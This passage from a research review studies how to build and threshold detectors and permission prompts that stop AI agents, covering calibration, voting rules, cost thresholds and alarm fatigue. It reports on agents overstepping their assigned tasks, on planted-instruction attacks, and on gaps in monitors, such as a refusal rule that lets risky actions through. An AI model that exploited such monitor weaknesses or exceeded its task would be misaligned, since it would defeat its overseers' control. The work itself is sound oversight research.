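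A small remainder would also be ambiguous. The lists from Lin's automated raters looked nested because some raters flagged nearly everyone, and a list that long contains most shorter lists however the raters rank people. When Lin made every rater flag the same number of people, the raters still chose differently for 18% of participants. Researchers can check for this by having annotators rank a set of steps, or pick the same number from it, instead of flagging as many as they like.

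### Tests still to run on stop labels

There is much less evidence on stop labels than the available tests could provide. Besides the base-rate calculation, it includes Pochampally's paraphrases and matched pairs, the typing errors that Zavattari and colleagues confirmed, and an accidental test of instructions in Modgil's study. In that test, a clearer briefing changed one annotator's flag count by far more than the three final counts differed from one another. None of these studies reports asking annotators about identical steps again after a delay, having them judge one another's reasons, comparing the log lines they cite, or inferring their policies from a large set of labels.

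The effect of beliefs about the agent is also unmeasured. Zhao and colleagues showed their labelling model how each run continued, which should remove disagreement about what the agent would do next. But they didn't collect a second set of labels without the continuation, and they used a model rather than people. A direct test would have several people label the same steps twice, first with the rest of the run hidden and then with it visible. If their labels converged, outcome labels would be the natural remedy. Otherwise, the disagreement would have to come from something else, such as strictness or values.

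Asking annotators to label steps again would take little effort, but a random sample would contain so many unflagged steps that even careless annotators would look consistent. The repeat should include every step that anyone flagged and some that nobody did, and researchers should compare self-agreement with agreement between people on that same set. For Modgil's run, each annotator would see the 23 flagged actions again, in context and with enough unflagged ones that the selection doesn't reveal which were flagged.

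## Whether the training target changes the detector

The most relevant experiments tested classifiers for text moderation, not classifiers that oversee agents. Researchers trained classifiers on majority labels, soft labels or individual annotators' labels from the same dataset. The choice of target barely changed which label a classifier picked, but it changed the classifier's probabilities much more. A developer can get most of the improvement in those probabilities by adjusting a classifier after training.

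### Three targets on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted, and also trained three classifiers on the posts. All three started from BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and classified each post as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". One learned the majority label and another learned the soft label. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and the team averaged these outputs to get an answer.

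| | Majority label | Soft label | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

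Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can solve the problem of disputed posts and that annotation has to change. However, they measure accuracy as agreement with the majority label, which soft labels had little chance of improving. The majority label has the largest share of each soft label, so a model that learned either target perfectly would choose the majority label for every post.

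The majority label on a disputed post could also easily change with a different panel. If there were only two labels and every true split of opinion were equally likely beforehand, a new panel of three would match the majority of a two-to-one vote only 63% of the time. Compared with that rough estimate, 58% is not especially poor.

The result for the annotator-specific model is harder to interpret. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs recombines the separate judgments and can obscure minority views. The evaluation also compares the averaged output for 106 simulated annotators with the votes of three real ones. Comparing each output with its own annotator's labels would have been a more direct test.

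The clearest effect of the training target is that the models became less confident in their wrong answers, which an operator would want. But averaging many outputs lowers confidence by itself whenever the outputs differ. The published figures cover only wrong answers, so the models may have become less confident in right answers too. The team also didn't recalibrate the majority-label model, and doing so might have lowered its confidence just as much.

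Training annotator-specific models also requires data that identifies who gave each label. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compares methods by their cross-entropy against the annotators' votes, where lower is better. On tweets labelled by anonymous annotators, a model trained on soft labels scored 0.76 and an ensemble of separate models scored 0.97. On abusive conversations with chatbots, where the data identified all eight annotators, the soft-label model scored 0.98 and the ensemble scored 0.68. The conversation dataset was also much smaller, so anonymity may not be the only reason for the reversal.

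### Three targets in Arabic

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, ran a similar comparison and also measured how closely the predictions matched the annotators' votes. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of the comments overall.

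Carelessness explains only some of that disagreement. When 96 comments came up again in later batches, annotators repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time, but two annotators agreed with each other on only about 77% of comments.

Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models on each of the three targets. Averaged over the dialects, F1 against the majority label was between 0.751 and 0.755 for every target. None of their 16 separate comparisons between majority labels and an alternative showed a clear difference in F1.

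The predictions did move slightly closer to the votes. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with annotator-specific models. Only five of the 16 changes were clearly different from zero, and one of those was for the worse.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on disputed comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six of eight. This happens when a model makes all its predictions less extreme. For example, if a stop detector lowers its output from 95% to 80% for all likely stops, its error falls from 28 points to 13 on steps that two of three annotators flagged, but rises from 5 points to 20 on steps that all three flagged.

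Some of that penalty is unavoidable. If each annotator independently flags a certain kind of step 80% of the time, a panel of three will flag it unanimously about half the time. When it does, an accurate output of 80% is scored as 20 points too low.

The choice of model had a larger effect than the choice of target. GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers prompted without training it on the comments, had an F1 of 0.80 on the combined test set, compared with 0.77 for the better fine-tuned model. Although these scores were close, GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 3% to 11% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while the fine-tuned models missed 12% to 26%. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms. Two stop detectors with similar F1 scores could also differ greatly in how many stops they miss.

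### Calibration to a majority label

A classifier is calibrated to majority labels if the majority agrees with it on 80% of the items where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

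Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that expected calibration error (ECE), measured against the majority label, makes no sense when annotators inherently disagree. Suppose 30% of a large panel would stop the agent at each of 100 steps, so the majority label is always "continue". A detector that gives "continue" a probability of 70% predicts the votes exactly, but its ECE is 0.30 because its answer matches the majority label every time. A detector that gives "continue" a probability of 100% has the best possible ECE, zero, even though it differs from the panel's vote share by 30 percentage points at every step.

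Baan and colleagues found the same thing on real data, using about 1,500 of the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, with 100 votes each. An "oracle" that repeated the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained in the ordinary way.

A developer who wants the probability that a majority would stop the agent can still use ECE, but that probability is not the share of people who would stop it.

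Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the model with the votes on each item:

- The distance between the two distributions, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - s_k|$, where $q_k$ is the model's probability for label $k$ and $s_k$ is its share of the votes.
- The model's entropy minus the entropy of the votes, which is positive when the model is less decided than the annotators.
- Whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as the annotators do.

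For a yes-or-no detector, the first is the gap between the predicted and actual share of stop votes, and the third shows only whether the detector picked the majority label.

The distance measure works well with 100 votes per item but can mislead with three. Suppose 10% of annotators would flag a step. A panel of three will usually not flag it. A detector that outputs 0% then differs from the panel's vote share by 10 points on average, while one that outputs the true 10% differs by almost 15. When stops are rare, the measure can therefore give a better score to a detector that never interrupts than to an accurate one.

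The Brier score avoids this by squaring the differences, $\sum_k (q_k - s_k)^2$. In the same example it averages 0.06 for the detector that outputs 10% and 0.08 for the one that outputs 0%. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a version of the distance measure with three votes per comment. Their annotator-specific models could predict only shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so part of those models' small advantage may come from the measure.

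### Temperature scaling

The most common way to recalibrate a finished classifier is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$, which the developer fits on held-out data:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For a yes-or-no detector, $T = 2$ turns an output of 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%.

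Temperature scaling never changes the order in which such a detector ranks steps. If the operator also lowers the threshold from 95% to 81%, the detector interrupts at the same steps as before. Scaling makes the output easier to interpret, but it can't help the detector catch a danger it ranked too low.

The best temperature depends on the labels used to fit it. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised RoBERTa's expected calibration error, which fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distance between its predictions and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer predictions were very far from the votes, but fewer matched them almost exactly.

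Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to single labels and another to vote shares for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. The vote-share temperature was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the single-label temperature instead raised the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 on photographs, but by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs, where people disagree more. The three models with some of the largest differences were right only about half the time, so their figures are less reliable.

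Fitting a temperature to majority labels can worsen a model's calibration against individual votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* gives an artificial example in which one cluster of items always splits annotators 70 to 30. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its error against individual votes rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. Temperature scaling on majority labels brings a model closer to the votes only if the model starts out overconfident even about the majority label.

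### Recalibrating or retraining

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of changing the training target with the benefit of calibration. It used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the comments.

The team trained two models that differed only in their target: one used the majority label and the other used the spread of votes. Measured against the majority label, the majority-label model had an F1 of 0.685 and the vote-spread model had 0.696. The team then used the Brier score to measure how far each model's predictions were from the votes.

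| Model and adjustment | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a 12-parameter map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With the same kind of map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on soft labels, with a map fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |
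| Estimated floor | 0.069 | 100% |

The map is a more flexible form of temperature scaling. It computes $q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$ from the model's probabilities $p$, with nine numbers in $W$ and three in $b$. It can therefore correct a model that predicts "mild" too often, which a single temperature can't do.

No model can reach a score of zero, because five votes are only a sample. Even a model that knew the true shares $\pi_k$ would have an expected Brier score of $(1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2)/5$, or 0.096 for a comment that divides people 60 to 40. Bisharat and colleagues estimated the average floor at 0.069 using the observed shares instead of the true ones, which understates the floor by about a fifth when there are five votes. The true floor is probably nearer 0.09, so the models were somewhat closer to their limit than the percentages indicate.

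#### The order of the steps

Soft-label training appears to add almost nothing in the table because it comes last. Without calibration, the model trained on soft labels already scored 0.155. If the table had begun with training, soft labels would have accounted for 0.139 of the total improvement of 0.157, and calibration for 0.018.

Either method alone gives most of the benefit of using both. The argument for calibrating first is that it takes less work, since the developer can keep the existing model. Still, the last 0.007 gained from soft-label training doesn't seem to be due to chance. A similar gain appeared when the team hid one vote per comment and tested the models on it, and again in all five reruns with different random seeds.

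Singh and colleagues found that soft labels brought models closer to the votes, but they didn't recalibrate the majority-label models they used for comparison. Recalibrating those models, without retraining them, might have achieved part of the same improvement.

Calibrating to votes doesn't require several votes per item. In a comparison by Bisharat and colleagues, fitting the map to one vote per comment gave a Brier score of 0.146, the same as fitting it to all five. The map has only 12 parameters to estimate from thousands of comments. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* also found that one vote per item was enough.

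This is useful for agents because live interventions supply one vote per step. A developer could train a detector on recorded runs and then calibrate it to live users, so that an output of 20% means about a fifth of users interrupt at such steps. The calibration labels must be individual votes, because majority labels would bring back the original problem.

#### Other datasets and groups

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more datasets. The percentages are again shares of the possible improvement.

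| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to vote shares | Soft-label training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying (3 grades) | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony (yes or no) | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse of chatbots (5 grades) | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling gave most of the achievable gain each time. The more flexible map helped only on the bullying data. On the abuse data, even the best combination closed only a third of the gap.

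The irony data also recorded annotators' gender, and men's and women's majority labels differed on 26% of items. Adding soft-label training to a calibrated model improved its Brier score from 0.212 to 0.205 for men's votes and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women's, so the model still fitted women's votes less well. The team didn't test an annotator-specific model, which might have fitted both groups better.

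#### The severe comments

Among the bullying comments, 487 (5%) had "severe" as their majority label. These are the closest parallel to rare, dangerous steps in an agent's run, and soft-label training gave no reliable gain on them. After calibration, the majority-label model had a slightly better Brier score on them, by about 0.006, but it was ahead in only six of ten test splits.

The two calibrated models assigned different labels to 19% of comments but differed on whether a comment was severe for only 2%. The majority-label model classified 4.4% of comments as severe, and the soft-label model 3.5%. An operator who switched to soft labels without reconsidering the threshold could therefore get fewer stops.

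### Predicted disagreement and deferral

A classifier could still be useful if it were least certain where people disagree, because an operator could refer those items to a human reviewer. When Bisharat and colleagues used their model's entropy to pick out disputed comments, the AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence correlated weakly with the annotators' disagreement, at about 0.12, whether they trained it on soft or majority labels.

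Bazaid and Zubiaga's fine-tuned models did somewhat better, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.67. But a simple baseline given only the set of words in each comment reached about 0.6. Soft labels raised the AUROC in seven of eight tests, by at most 0.04.

Kohli's models tracked disagreement better on ChaosNLI, but they learned from 100 votes per item. With only three or five votes, researchers also have a noisier measure of how divided people are.

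People don't find disputed items easy to recognise either. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that sends contentious comments to a panel of moderators. Its model and human raters were both 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would split over a comment. The model was 77% accurate at predicting the majority vote.

Choosing items for review by low confidence can also pick the wrong ones. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be highest on posts that divide people, such as satire or reclaimed slurs. It recommends choosing posts for value-laden review with a signal that developers have checked against human disagreement. A separate model trained on disagreement could provide such a signal, and *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) includes this kind of model among its methods.

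Bisharat and colleagues also tested whether better knowledge of disagreement would improve deferral. They set aside 30% of comments for human review and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Setting aside the comments with the lowest model confidence gave 77.0% accuracy, while setting aside those with the highest true vote entropy gave 75.0%. Combining the two gave 77.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for confidence alone.

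With half the comments removed, the combination did better, at 82.8% compared with 79.7%. But the removed comments were the most disputed ones, whose majority labels are the least reliable, so part of that gain comes from an easier test.

These results support using confidence to find items where the model's label is likely to differ from the majority label. They don't show that reviewers have nothing to add on disputed items. If an operator refers steps to the user because different users would want different things, accuracy on the remaining steps is the wrong measure of success.

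### What an agent experiment would need

For text moderation, a developer with an overconfident model should recalibrate it before paying to retrain it. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels is unlikely to make the classifier choose noticeably better labels. It may improve the probabilities slightly more than recalibration alone, but the developer will see this only by scoring them against annotators' votes.

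The training target could matter more for stop detectors, because majority labels can remove every example of one kind of stop. If only one annotator in three ever flags exposed passwords, those steps get the same majority label as harmless ones. Training on these labels doesn't teach a detector to rank exposed passwords above harmless steps, and temperature scaling won't change the ranking. Soft labels would preserve the difference. Most of the flagged actions in Modgil's run had only one flag, so this loss could be large.

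To test whether the training target changes the detector, researchers would need several people's labels on many complete runs. They would train the same base model on majority labels, soft labels and individual annotators' labels, and calibrate every version the same way. Comparing the soft-label version with one trained on artificially softened majority labels would show whether the votes themselves had helped. They would not need a version trained on randomly drawn votes, because Gheibi and Ghazizadeh showed that training on such votes has the same expected loss as training on soft labels.

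Researchers should compute the majority labels and the vote shares from the same votes, collected in one round of annotation, as in the digit experiments by Pavlovic and colleagues. They should keep some annotators' votes out of training and calibration for testing. Each run should be entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

To compare the detectors, researchers should set each one's threshold to produce the same rate of false stops, then count the stops it misses. They should report results for unanimous and disputed steps separately. They should also include planted dangers, such as an exposed password, because votes can't reveal a danger that every annotator overlooked. If a detector has annotator-specific outputs, researchers should test each one against that annotator's own labels before averaging them.

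The test set would have to be much larger than current ones, such as Guo and colleagues', which had 37 interventions. Suppose two detectors give different answers on 15% of the steps that need a stop, and one catches five percentage points more of those steps than the other. Measuring that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 470 steps that need a stop. At six majority stops per run, as in Modgil's data, the test set alone would require about 80 labelled runs.

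## How divided votes should become a decision to stop

Whatever target a developer trains on, someone has to turn the detector's output into a decision to stop or continue at every step. The right cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a step needs a stop, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false stop and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed one. Stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and continuing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

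$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a missed stop does nine times as much harm as a false one, the agent should be stopped whenever the probability that it needs stopping is above 10%. Just above that threshold, about nine stops in ten are false, but the tenth prevents enough harm to justify them. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version of this threshold and gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

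$C_{\text{miss}}$ should include only the loss that a stop would prevent. Vasudev and colleagues use a condition of the same form, $p > d/(r+d)$. The share of runs broken, $d$, replaces the loss from a false stop, and the share rescued, $r$, replaces $C_{\text{miss}}$.

The probability must also match the setting where the detector will run. Because stops are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, a detector trained on a benchmark will overestimate $p$ in ordinary work. Elkan gives a correction that amounts to multiplying the detector's odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. If a detector is trained on data like DelegationBench, where 55% of answers were stops, and then used where only 5% of steps need a stop, the correction turns an output of 50% into about 4%, which is below the 10% threshold. The correction assumes that harmless steps look the same in both settings,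 and that dangerous steps do too.

### Vote shares and the probability of harm

In the formula, $p$ is the probability that the agent will do avoidable harm if it continues. A detector trained on soft labels instead estimates the share of people who would stop the agent, which can be a very different number.

Suppose three annotators all think a step has a 12% chance of causing harm, and all use the 10% threshold for stopping. They all vote to stop, so the vote share is 100%. If they think the chance is 8%, the vote share is 0%. The votes already reflect how the annotators weigh harm against unnecessary stops, so an operator who weighs the two again to set a threshold for the vote share counts that tradeoff twice.

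To convert one number into the other, a developer needs cases with both votes and outcomes. Breast screening has many such cases. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 Norwegian women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Screening found cancer in 16% of cases when both radiologists flagged the mammogram and in 2% when only one did. Among women whom neither flagged, 0.2% were diagnosed with breast cancer within the next two years.

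In these data, a vote share of one half, meaning that one of two radiologists flagged the mammogram, corresponds to a 2% probability of cancer. If a missed cancer is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, only mammograms with two flags exceed the threshold. If it is treated as 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1% and one flag is enough. These figures apply only to the question the radiologists answered. A flag meant any score above "normal", including "probably benign". Under a stricter question, each flag would have indicated a higher probability of cancer.

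For agents, a developer could record how often steps with zero, one, two or three flags led to harm, then use those frequencies to convert the detector's output into an estimated probability of harm. Each kind of step would need its own figures, because a lone flag on an exposed password may be a stronger sign of harm than a lone flag on a clumsy edit. The annotators, their instructions and the agent would also have to resemble those in deployment. Even with 1,000 lone-flag steps, 20 of them harmful, the 95% interval for the harm rate would run from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

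The sample must include steps that nobody flagged, or it can't reveal dangers that everyone missed. It must also include steps that the detector would have stopped, which the developer can let run in a copy of the environment. When outcomes are unknown, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate the probability that the agent should be stopped at a given step, but only if its assumptions about annotators' errors hold.

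### Costs that differ from step to step

Using a single threshold treats every missed stop as equally harmful. In Elkan's card example, a bank earns $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for stopping an agent should be much lower when it is about to drop a customer database than when it is about to overwrite a scratch file.

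Kang and Mussmann define the cost of a mistake as the gap in reward between two possible actions. They estimate that gap from annotators' votes, a measurement's distance to a cut-off, or one person's rating. They say that external costs, such as legal liability, can replace the vote-based ones.

Error weights for stops are better set independently of the votes. On the online comments that Kang and Mussmann studied, their vote-weighted error had almost no rank correlation (0.02) with a score that emphasises finding the rarer class. Comments in that class tended to divide annotators, so mistakes on them counted for less. Stops are also the rarer class, so weighting errors by votes could understate how serious missed stops are. Kang and Mussmann also warn that agreement may not reflect importance and that unanimity can reflect a shared bias.

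Costs seem to matter more in the decision than in training. Besides training only on clear majorities, Kang and Mussmann tried methods such as weighting the loss by cost, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets. Elkan had earlier recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Keeping costs out of training also lets an operator change them without retraining the detector.

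### Majority, quorum and lone dissenters

A team that has votes but no outcomes may prefer a voting rule, either to label training steps or to combine several detectors. Suppose each annotator independently flags 60% of the steps that need a stop and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For the last column, also suppose that 5% of steps need a stop and that a miss is as bad as nine false stops.

| Rule | Needed stops caught | Harmless steps flagged | Cost per 1,000 steps, in false stops |
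|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 60% | 10% | 275 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% | 185 |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 286 |
| Majority of five | 68% | 1% | 151 |
| Any two of five | 91% | 8% | 117 |
| Any one of five | 99% | 41% | 394 |

Letting any one annotator trigger a stop catches nearly every harmful step, but it also flags 27% of harmless steps with three annotators and 41% with five. In this example, a missed stop would have to be about 16 times as bad as a false one for this rule to beat a majority vote among three annotators. Requiring two votes out of five works better than either extreme.

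*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains why. For a large group to be better than its members at both catching real cases and avoiding false flags, the quorum, as a share of the group, must be between the rate at which individuals flag harmless cases and the rate at which they flag real ones. The annotators in the earlier example catch only 40% of true stops and wrongly flag 5% of other steps, so a majority is above that range. With nine such annotators, a majority catches 27% of true stops, while a quorum of three catches 77% and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless steps. The theory assumes independent judgments and shared aims, so it is less useful when annotators disagree about what counts as harm.

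The one-dissenter rule causes fewer unnecessary stops when annotators rarely raise false alarms. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 screens. A single radiologist correctly passed 99.2% of the women without cancer and caught 63.9% of the cancers. Referring every woman flagged by either of two radiologists or by a pair of radiographers would have raised the share of cancers caught to 76.9%, while increasing the referral rate only from 1.24% to 2.04%.

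The extra flags also bring more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms across 99,013 screens. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that three ways of combining radiologists' votes all raised true positives and cut false positives, but the gains levelled off at around nine readers.

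### Second looks and expert vetoes

A flag from only one person can trigger a review instead of a stop. In the Norwegian programme, any flag led to a discussion, and the radiologists dismissed three-quarters of the cases that only one of them had flagged. They also made mistakes in these discussions. Women whose flagged mammograms they dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings, compared with women whose mammograms neither radiologist had flagged.

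Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated version for coding agents. A fast classifier reviews each risky action, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check re-examines whatever it flags. The second check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but it also raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. An operator who adds a second check should therefore count the correct flags it overturns as well as the false ones.

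Under an expert veto, one qualified person's flag stops the agent regardless of how the others vote. This suits dangers like the exposed password in the earlier example, as long as the operator has measured the specialist's record in that field. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, two specialist breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught, but months of screening experience did not correlate with how many cancers a radiologist detected.

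### False stops over a whole run

An error rate that looks small for one step can be large for a run. If a detector wrongly stops a fraction $f$ of harmless steps, independently, the share of harmless runs of $n$ steps that it interrupts at least once is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With a 3% false-stop rate per step and 56 steps, the length of Modgil's debugging run, 82% of harmless runs would be interrupted at least once, and the average run would have 1.7 false stops. To interrupt only 10% of harmless runs, the rate must be below 0.19% per step. Even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reports would interrupt about a fifth of runs with 56 such tool calls. False stops probably cluster because neighbouring steps look alike, in which case fewer runs would be interrupted, but each of those would have more interruptions.

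The damage from a false stop depends on what the stop does. In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, so a false stop usually means one retry. The system hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A lower threshold is justified when false stops do little damage, but an operator should check that this is the case. In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, limiting interventions to three per run didn't prevent the losses described earlier.

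### Execute, ask or refuse

*SAFETY SENTRY* includes the type of stop in the detector's output. Its model, fine-tuned from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, gives probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ for executing the action, asking the user and refusing. It refuses if $p_R$ is at least as high as each of the others. If not, it calculates

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the action when $q_E$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it asks. An operator can change $\tau$ without retraining the model, and no value of $\tau$ can overturn a refusal.

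At $\tau = 0.68$, the model asked about 5% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. It refused 93% of the actions labelled for refusal. On an email service absent from its training data, the rate of needless questions rose to 16.5%.

If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of $\tau$ implies that a missing question is $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times as bad as a needless one. That is about twice as bad at 0.68 and nine times as bad at 0.90. The best-balanced thresholds were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. That order is sensible, but the team found these values by minimising the sum of two error rates, not by estimating the harm from each error. Taken literally, 0.38 means that a needless question about a ticket is worse than a missing one.

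The fixed refusal rule can also let an action through when the model gives "refuse" a high probability. Suppose the model gives an action a 50% probability of "execute", 45% of "refuse" and 5% of "ask". The rule doesn't refuse the action, because "execute" is more likely, and $q_E$ is 0.91, so at $\tau = 0.68$ the action goes ahead. A rule that weighted a miss nine times as heavily as a false stop would block this action, because it has a 45% chance of being unacceptable. An operator could catch such cases by adding a separate, low threshold for $p_R$.

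The labels don't show how votes relate to harm either. Because the authors resolved the disagreements between the two labelling models, the detector's probabilities estimate the final label rather than how the models split.

User profiles adjust the boundary between executing and asking. A cautious profile might require confirmation before irreversible changes, while a permissive one approves certain routine work in advance. An adversarial profile imitates an attacker who has planted instructions to bypass a safety limit. On pairs of cases where adding a profile changed the right answer, *SAFETY SENTRY*'s model was 88.4% accurate without the profile and 87.0% with it. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, without fine-tuning, fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. These profiles stated their conditions explicitly. In a smaller test with contradictory or outdated profiles, *SAFETY SENTRY*'s model was 81% accurate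 and executed 12% of the actions it should have asked about.

### The user's own standard

Letting the affected user set the standard avoids having to combine other people's votes, but users may not decide much in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action, and another saw only the actions a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

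The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. This group blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who approved everything individually and 54% for those who had the model's help. Participants had approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules.

Some of those approvals may reflect what people wanted. The rules of 31 participants led to a question about phoning the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 said yes, although the task hadn't included the call. Yan therefore measures task authorisation and personal preference separately. The comparison between groups is also weaker than in a fully randomised study, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group.

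*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may approve actions repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If so, a detector trained on past approvals to learn a user's standard would instead learn when the user had stopped paying attention. Refusals are rarer but probably better evidence, because the user has to decide to click "no".

### Asking the user, and alarm fatigue

When votes are divided, asking the user seems like a natural middle course, because it is less disruptive than a block and leaves the choice with the user. It helps only if the user reads the question, and people who see many warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

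Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

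Two smaller sources report similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

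Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan's rules group saw 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about, while the group that saw all 18 prompts approved 40%.

Better prompts appear to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people approval requests, half of them unsafe. An unsafe action could look harmless on its own, such as sending an approved auditor a file that earlier steps had filled with data the user wanted kept private. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a prompt that gave the original restriction, the full history and a statement of what the actions would do together, they approved 24%. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5%, but the difference between the log and the statement could be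 due to chance. The prompt with the statement also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

These rates determine when asking the user is worthwhile. Let $h$ be the share of dangerous actions that a user rejects when asked, and assume the user approves every harmless one. Asking then has an expected loss of $C_{\text{ask}} + p(1-h)\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The table uses assumed losses of 1 for a question, 10 for a false block and 90 for a missed stop.

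| Share of dangerous actions the user rejects | Ask when $p$ is above | Block when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (an attentive user) | 1.2% | 47% |
| 76% (Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown) | 1.5% | 28% |
| 45% (Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt) | 2.5% | 15% |
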